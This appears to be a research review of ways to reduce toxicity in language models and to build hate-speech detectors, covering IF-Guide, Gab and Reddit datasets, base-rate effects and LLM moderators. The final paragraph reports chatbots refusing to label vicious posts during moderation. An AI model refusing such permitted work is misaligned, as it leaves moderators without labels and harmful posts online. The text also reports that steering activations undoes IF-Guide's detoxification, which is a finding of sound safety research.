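### Tracing toxicity to training tokens

*IF-GUIDE* describes a method that estimates whether training on a passage makes the model write toxic text, rather than whether the passage itself looks toxic.

It uses influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one part of its training data counted slightly more. The score for each training token is

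*S* = −(*g*ₜₒₓ − *g*ₛₐfₑ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*.

Here ∇*L* is how the token's loss changes with each of the model's weights. *g*ₜₒₓ and *g*ₛₐfₑ are the average effects of the weights on the probability of toxic and harmless continuations. *H* describes the curvature of the loss and adjusts for how sensitive the loss is to each weight. A token gets a high score if training on it makes toxic continuations more likely relative to harmless ones. Subtracting *g*ₛₐfₑ stops common words such as "the" from scoring high just because they help the model predict all kinds of text.

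The program starts with documents that have many high-scoring tokens. It selects those tokens and their immediate neighbors until it has 2% of the corpus. The loss is log *p* for the selected tokens instead of the usual −log *p*, so training makes them less likely.

This worked much better than deleting influential documents. In an early test, the researchers removed the half of the corpus that a standard influence function rated as most responsible for toxicity. Toxicity fell by only about a third, and the model became much less fluent.

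In the main experiment, they trained models on a billion tokens of OpenWebText and had them continue each prompt 25 times. The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights. The first two columns give the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation, according to a general toxicity classifier and one trained to detect implicit hate. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

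| Method | Toxic | Implicitly toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 56% | 18.7 |
| Word filter | 45% | 46% | 18.5 |
| Toxicity filter | 36% | 41% | 18.6 |
| DPO | 43% | 41% | 19.1 |
| Reward model during writing | 14% | 28% | |
| IF-Guide | 7% | 23% | 22.2 |

IF-Guide had the lowest toxicity on both measures, but it was less effective against implicit hate and had the highest perplexity. Its perplexity may be higher because training keeps pushing down a selected word's probability even when it is already very low, whereas SLUNG's unlikelihood penalty shrinks almost to nothing at that point. Fine-tuning finished models with IF-Guide raised perplexity less, by at most 6.5% in models with up to 12 billion weights.

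The comparison may favor IF-Guide. The researchers chose its toxic reference examples from RealToxicityPrompts, which they also used for testing, though with different prompts. They used the same classifier to choose the examples and to score the general toxicity results. The toxicity filter also had the advantage of that classifier, but not of the reference examples.

The paper suggests that IF-Guide models avoid learning toxic concepts at all, but one of its own experiments casts doubt on this. The researchers found a toxicity direction in the trained model's activations. Pushing the activations one way along this direction had no effect, but pushing them the other way made the output toxic for every prompt. The model had evidently kept the ability to write toxic text, and someone with access to its weights could make it do so. The main experiments also didn't test whether the model could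 still recognize hate speech.

Computing the scores takes a lot of processing time but is probably feasible. Scoring a billion tokens with a small model in place of the larger one took 7.5 hours on one high-end processor. At that rate, Dolma's three trillion tokens would take 22,500 processor-hours, or about a month on 31 processors.

### The people who read it

All these methods depend at some point on people who read hateful text and label it. IF-Guide needs no new human labels, but the classifier that selects its toxic examples was trained on comments that people had rated. Developers can reuse labels, but people have to read and label more text to cover new slang, another language or a different definition of hate speech.

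Some of this work is poorly paid. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME investigation, Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI had used outsourced workers in Kenya to make ChatGPT less toxic. Labelling with language models could reduce the amount people have to read, though someone still has to check the models' labels.

### Whether to remove hateful text

The best evidence for removing hateful text comes from Longpre and colleagues. Removing documents that scored above 0.5 cut the model's toxic output by 35% and its ability to recognise toxic text by only 1.8%. The benefit doesn't depend on anyone adding a label or steering the model later, which matters when a developer releases a base model for others to use. Developers who need to detect hate speech can train a separate classifier instead of relying on their chatbot.

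The best evidence for keeping some hateful text comes from SLUNG, where toxic sentences improved recognition and harmless sentences from the same documents did not. A chatbot needs to recognize hate speech when a user makes a disguised request for it or asks whether a colleague's message was racist. The 4chan mixing experiment also suggests that a model may be easier to detoxify if it has seen such text, though the results don't show that toxicity was the reason.

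The writing that C4's word list removed was often not hateful, so the damage to minority dialects is mainly an argument for more accurate filters rather than for keeping hateful text. Developers could check for this damage by testing a filter on a sample of text in each dialect before using it on a whole corpus.

Developers who want to keep some hateful text in their training data don't need to add any, because some gets past the filters, as it did in Dolma. A sensible compromise would be to remove pages that mostly promote hatred and keep news reports, histories and arguments in which people object to it. Telling them apart is difficult, especially when a news report quotes hateful statements.

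## Fringe posts as training and test data for hate-speech detectors

To filter hateful text out of a corpus, a developer needs a detector trained on hateful examples. Many of the examples used so far have come from Gab. Detectors trained on Gab posts can do well on other Gab posts, but those results are a poor guide to their performance on a mainstream site, where hate is rarer and the same words may mean something else.

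### Why detector builders want these posts

A random sample of under 28,000 Gab posts was enough to find 2,600 hateful examples. If 1% of posts on a mainstream site were hateful, finding that many there would take a random sample of about 260,000 posts, and 780,000 judgments if three people read each one.

Researchers collecting hate speech from mainstream sites often search for hateful keywords, which misses hate expressed in other words, or collect posts from users already known for hate. *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech* (Qian, Bethke and colleagues, 2019) describes a problem with collecting posts by user. In one Twitter dataset, nine people wrote all 1,972 racist tweets. A detector trained on those tweets could learn the habits of those nine people instead of how to recognize racism.

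Lima and colleagues suggested using unmoderated Gab text to build detectors, and released the posts that their strict rule had flagged as hateful. The rule flagged only posts that contained a listed slur and had a high Perspective score, so a detector trained on them would mostly learn to imitate the rule.

### The main datasets

Four resources come up repeatedly in this research. The table lists annotator agreement as Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but it also works when many annotators each read different posts.

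| Resource | How the text was chosen | Size | Labeled hateful | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab Hate Corpus | Random Gab posts | 27,665 | 9% | 0.25 |
| HateXplain, Gab part | Gab posts with listed words | 11,093 | 47% | 0.46 (both parts) |
| HateXplain, Twitter part | Tweets with listed words | 9,055 | 8% | |
| Qian and colleagues, Gab part | Conversations with a keyword | 33,776 | 43% | Not reported |
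| Qian and colleagues, Reddit part | Conversations with a keyword | 22,324 | 24% | Not reported |
| HateBERT's training text | Banned Reddit communities | 1.5 million | No labels | |

Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus*, based their labels on law, psychology, sociology and earlier research on hate speech. Annotators counted a post as hateful if it dehumanized people, attacked their dignity, incited violence or supported a hateful ideology such as white supremacy. They also recorded which group it targeted and how it was phrased. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) reports that 18 annotators made 86,529 judgments, with at least three for each post.

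*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annotators were unanimous on 75% of posts, but that Cohen's kappa was only 0.28. Because most posts were harmless, much of the agreement could have been due to chance.

Some of the disagreement among annotators is consistent enough for a model to learn, evidently because they have different but fairly stable ideas of what counts as hate. In *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict how each annotator would label a post. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flags) and is 1 for a perfect detector. Giving the model the annotator's identity raised its score on the Gab Hate Corpus from 0.685 to 0.765.

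High agreement doesn't always mean better labels. The two researchers who checked Lima and colleagues' rule reached a kappa of 0.92, but few of the posts they read were borderline. Half had already met the strict rule, and most of the others were harmless.

For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) hired 253 of the 621 crowd workers who took part in a trial. Three workers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and identified the groups it targeted. If most of them found a post hateful or offensive, workers also highlighted the words that justified the label, typically five or six out of 23. Detectors trained with these highlights showed less bias against the targeted groups.

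The highlights also show that a detector can pick out the right words and still misclassify the post. One post denied the Holocaust and wished that Hitler had killed all the Jews. A detector picked out several of the words people had highlighted but labeled the post offensive rather than hateful.

HateXplain's Gab posts are hateful far more often than its tweets, so a detector trained on the dataset could learn to recognize the site instead of the hate. Excluding posts on which all three workers disagreed, half of the Gab posts are hateful, compared with 8% of the tweets. A program that flagged every Gab post and no tweets would catch 88% of the hateful posts, and half of its flags would be correct. Researchers can easily check whether real detectors do this by scoring them separately on each site.

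Qian and colleagues collected whole conversations, so their annotators could see what a post was replying to. The Gab conversations all date from October 2018, the month of the Pittsburgh attack. Three workers read each conversation, identified hate speech using Facebook's definition, and wrote replies that might calm the conversation down. The dataset contains more than 40,000 of these replies, which are meant to train programs to write their own. When other workers compared replies from such programs with human replies, they chose the human reply as the most effective at least 70% of the time.

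HateBERT is a language model that becomes a hate-speech detector only after fine-tuning on labeled posts. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) built it by further training BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in missing words, on comments from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse or hate. Only 17% of the comments contained a word from a list of offensive terms. Given "Women are" to complete, BERT predicted "excluded", "encouraged" and "included", whereas HateBERT's top three predictions were all insults about intelligence.

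### Moving a detector to another site

Detectors of the same design perform differently depending on which site they are trained and tested on. Qian and colleagues' best F1 score was 0.896 on Gab and 0.775 on Reddit. They point out that the Reddit dataset was smaller, had longer posts and contained less hate. The share of hateful posts alone has a large effect on F1, since a program that flagged everything would score 0.60 on their Gab posts and 0.38 on their Reddit comments.

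A detector that wasn't trained on a site's own posts can do much worse on them than one that was. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022) compared detectors on Reddit comments containing slurs. Perspective, a general-purpose tool, classified 61% of the comments correctly, while a version of BERT trained on comments from the same dataset classified 89% correctly.

Perspective's main weakness was in distinguishing between different uses of a slur. It flagged 71% of the comments that used one as an insult, but also 53% of those that used one without insulting anyone or reclaiming the word, for example to discuss it. The trained model flagged 88% and 10%, respectively. Part of this gap comes from what the tools measure rather than where their training data came from, because Perspective scores toxicity, and a reader may find a comment toxic even if it only quotes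 a slur.

Both detectors often flagged reclaimed slurs, which people use for their own group in a friendly or neutral way. Perspective flagged 53% of the comments containing them, and the trained model flagged 47%. Adding information about the community where a comment appeared reduced this to 40%, without lowering the share of insults caught. This suggests that a detector trained on Gab, where slurs are usually hostile, would often misjudge them in communities that have reclaimed them.

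A detector can score lower on posts labeled under different rules from its training data, even when both sets of posts come from the same site. Caselli and colleagues fine-tuned HateBERT on three sets of tweets and tested each version on all three. The first set was labeled for offensive language, including swearing, the second for abuse aimed at a person or group, and the third for hatred of women or migrants. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labeled category and for all other tweets.

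| Trained to detect | Tested on offensive language | Tested on abuse | Tested on hatred of women or migrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 0.809 | 0.750 | 0.547 |
| Abuse | 0.713 | 0.765 | 0.624 |
| Hatred of women or migrants | 0.543 | 0.555 | 0.516 |

The first two datasets contain the same 14,100 tweets. Of these, 4,640 are labelled offensive, but only 2,927 are labelled abusive. A perfect abuse detector would therefore miss about a quarter of the offensive tweets in the test set. The version trained to detect hatred of women or migrants missed 82% of them, partly because its training labels led it to ignore attacks on anyone else.

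The lowest score in the table, which is harder to explain, came from testing the version trained on hatred of women or migrants on tweets from its own dataset. The version trained on abuse did better on those same tweets. The training and test tweets may have covered different events or used different words. The labeling rules can't account for the result, and neither can the share of hateful tweets, which was about 42% in both training and testing.

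HateBERT is evidence that some knowledge carries over between sites. After extra training on Reddit comments, it scored higher than ordinary BERT on all three tweet datasets when trained and tested on the same one, with the largest gain on abuse, from 0.727 to 0.765. Li and colleagues found a small gain in recognizing toxicity after pretraining on 4chan text, which also suggests that knowledge carries over. But the version of HateBERT trained on hatred of women or migrants did worse than BERT on the other two datasets, so exposure to hateful text doesn't help with every change of task.

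### When only 1% of posts are hateful

A detector can also fail on a new site just because there is less hate to find. If *π* is the share of posts that are hateful, *r* the share of hateful posts the detector catches, and *f* the share of other posts it wrongly flags, then

precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

Suppose a detector catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On a site where 1% of posts are hateful, the detector would catch 90 of the 100 hateful posts in a set of 10,000, but it would also flag 990 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 1,080 flags, or about 8%, would be correct.

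| Where the detector is used | Hateful posts | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain's Gab posts | 47% | 89% |
| A test set from the Gab Hate Corpus | 23% | 73% |
| The whole Gab Hate Corpus | 9% | 48% |
| Hypothetical mainstream site | 1% | 8% |

The test set in the second row comes from *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020). Hateful posts made up 23% of the test set (372 of 1,586) and 8% of the training set (2,027 of 24,353). Precision would therefore be much higher on the test set than on a random sample of Gab posts, although the test and training sets came from the same corpus.

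For half of its flags on the mainstream site to be correct, the detector would have to cut the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags from 10% to 0.9%. Raising the threshold for flagging a post reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more hate. Choosing a sensible threshold requires a labeled sample from the mainstream site, and if 1% of posts there are hateful, even 5,000 random posts would contain only about 50 hateful ones.

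Accuracy is also a misleading measure because hateful posts are rare. A program that called every post in the Gab Hate Corpus harmless would be right 91% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.475, the average of its F1 scores of 0.95 for harmless posts and 0 for hateful ones. Belay and colleagues trained a detector in the usual way, on the label that most annotators had chosen, and its macro F1 averaged 0.474, no better than calling every post harmless.

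A model trained on the annotators' disagreements scored much better, at 0.736. The 18 annotators were sorted into three groups whose members tended to agree, and the model predicted each group's label and took the majority of the three. Posts that only one group found hateful may have helped the model learn to separate hateful posts from the rest.

### Testing what language models write

Researchers also use detectors to grade the output of language models. To make RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues scored sentences from OpenWebText with Perspective and took 25,000 from each quarter of the 0-to-1 toxicity scale. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt, which gave them about 100,000 prompts. A model completes each prompt several times, and Perspective scores the completions. Researchers usually report each prompt's highest score, averaged across all prompts, or the share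 of prompts with at least one completion that scores 0.5 or more.

Both figures depend on how many times the model completes each prompt. If each completion has an independent 5% chance of being toxic, a model that writes 25 completions per prompt will produce at least one toxic completion for about 72% of prompts. Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG on 2,000 of the prompts, and the model completed each one only once, always choosing the most probable next token. Their results therefore can't be compared with results based on 25 completions per prompt.

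ToxiGen is a dataset of about 274,000 statements about 13 minority groups, which GPT-3 generated from examples of toxic or harmless statements about each group. Nearly all the toxic statements avoid slurs and swearing, so the dataset tests for politer hate speech. For some statements, a classifier steered GPT-3 toward text that the classifier itself would mislabel. Researchers can use ToxiGen to test a detector, or to prompt a model and score what it writes next. However, the subtle prejudice in GPT-3's output may differ from what people post on Gab or /pol/.

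### One classifier as both filter and judge

A toxicity test can exaggerate progress if it scores the model's output with the same classifier the developer used to filter the training data. The filter leaves in toxic text that the classifier doesn't recognize, and the test then misses similar text in the model's output.

Suppose an unfiltered model writes 100 hateful completions, of which a classifier detects 60. Filtering the training data with that classifier might prevent 54 of those 60 and none of the other 40. A test using the same classifier would show a 90% drop, from 60 to 6. The actual drop would be 54%, from 100 to 46, and most of the remaining hate would be the polite kind that the classifier misses. RealToxicityPrompts has a related weakness because it uses Perspective both to select prompts and to score completions.

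Using two different classifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues marked toxic training text with the fast classifier from Dolma and scored their models' output with Perspective. Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, also released the comments used to train Dolma's classifier, so the two probably miss some of the same hate speech. Having people read a random sample of the output, including completions with low scores, would show how much both had missed.

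### Test posts in the training data

Public test posts may already be in a language model's training corpus. The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, for example, are the first halves of sentences from OpenWebText. GPT-2 was trained on many of the same documents, so its training data probably included the second halves of some of these sentences. IF-Guide trained the models in its main experiment on part of OpenWebText and tested them with RealToxicityPrompts. Memorized endings could make a model look more toxic than it would with new prompts.

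For detection, the error is more likely to inflate the model's score. Mathew and colleagues put HateXplain and its labels on GitHub, a public site for sharing code and data. A language model trained on those files could reproduce a test post's label without being able to classify a new post. If the training data contained only the posts, the advantage would be smaller, though the model might still recognize their slang more easily than that of newer posts.

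Developers can check an open corpus for contamination by searching it for the exact wording of test posts. For a closed model, a better test is to use posts written after the model's training data was collected, with labels that researchers keep private. If the model does much worse on these than on equally difficult old posts, contamination is a likely cause, although new slang could also lower its score.

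The datasets can also overlap. The Gab Hate Corpus and HateXplain both draw on Gab posts from the site's first two years or so. Anyone who trains a detector on one and tests it on the other should first remove posts that appear in both, and preferably posts by users who appear in both.

### Language models as detectors

Language models can also moderate posts by checking them against a written policy. They don't need thousands of labeled examples, and a model trained on a wide range of text may recognize a conspiracy theory or code word absent from a small classifier's training data. Earlier detectors were known to be weak at detecting coded and indirect hate, and ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) created a separate benchmark for it in *Latent Hatred*.

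Tests on web pages in 2025 and 2026 gave mixed results. In Mendu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o missed about two in five of the pages that promoted hate or violence. In Nikolaev and Mattheis' search of Dolma, Gemma and GPT-4o mini together recognized at least one calm, slur-free extremist text and raised few false alarms. If the documents that Mattheis read were typical, the two models wrongly flagged about 100 of 200,000 documents, a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.05%, compared with 10% for the hypothetical detector above. How much coded hate they missed is unknown.

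GPT-4o mini rejected 78% of the documents that Llama had flagged and 44% of those that Gemma had flagged. A site that switched models could therefore start removing quite different posts without changing its policy. Newer models may agree more, but a moderator would have to test that on the site's own posts.

Having a second model check the first one's flags works best when the two make different mistakes. If a second detector with the same error rates but unrelated errors checked the 1,080 flags on the mainstream site, it would keep 81 of the 90 hateful posts and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, raising the share of correct flags from 8% to 45%. If both models misclassified the same jokes and news reports, the second check would add little.

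Unlike older classifiers, a chatbot trained to avoid hateful material may refuse to label a post, especially a vicious one, and researchers have to decide how to count refusals. Suppose a model reads 100 hateful posts, flags 70, misses 10 and refuses to label 20. Its recall is 88% if the refusals are left out, 70% if they count as misses and 90% if they count as flags. On a live site, software that treats refusals as "not hateful" leaves some of the worst posts online.
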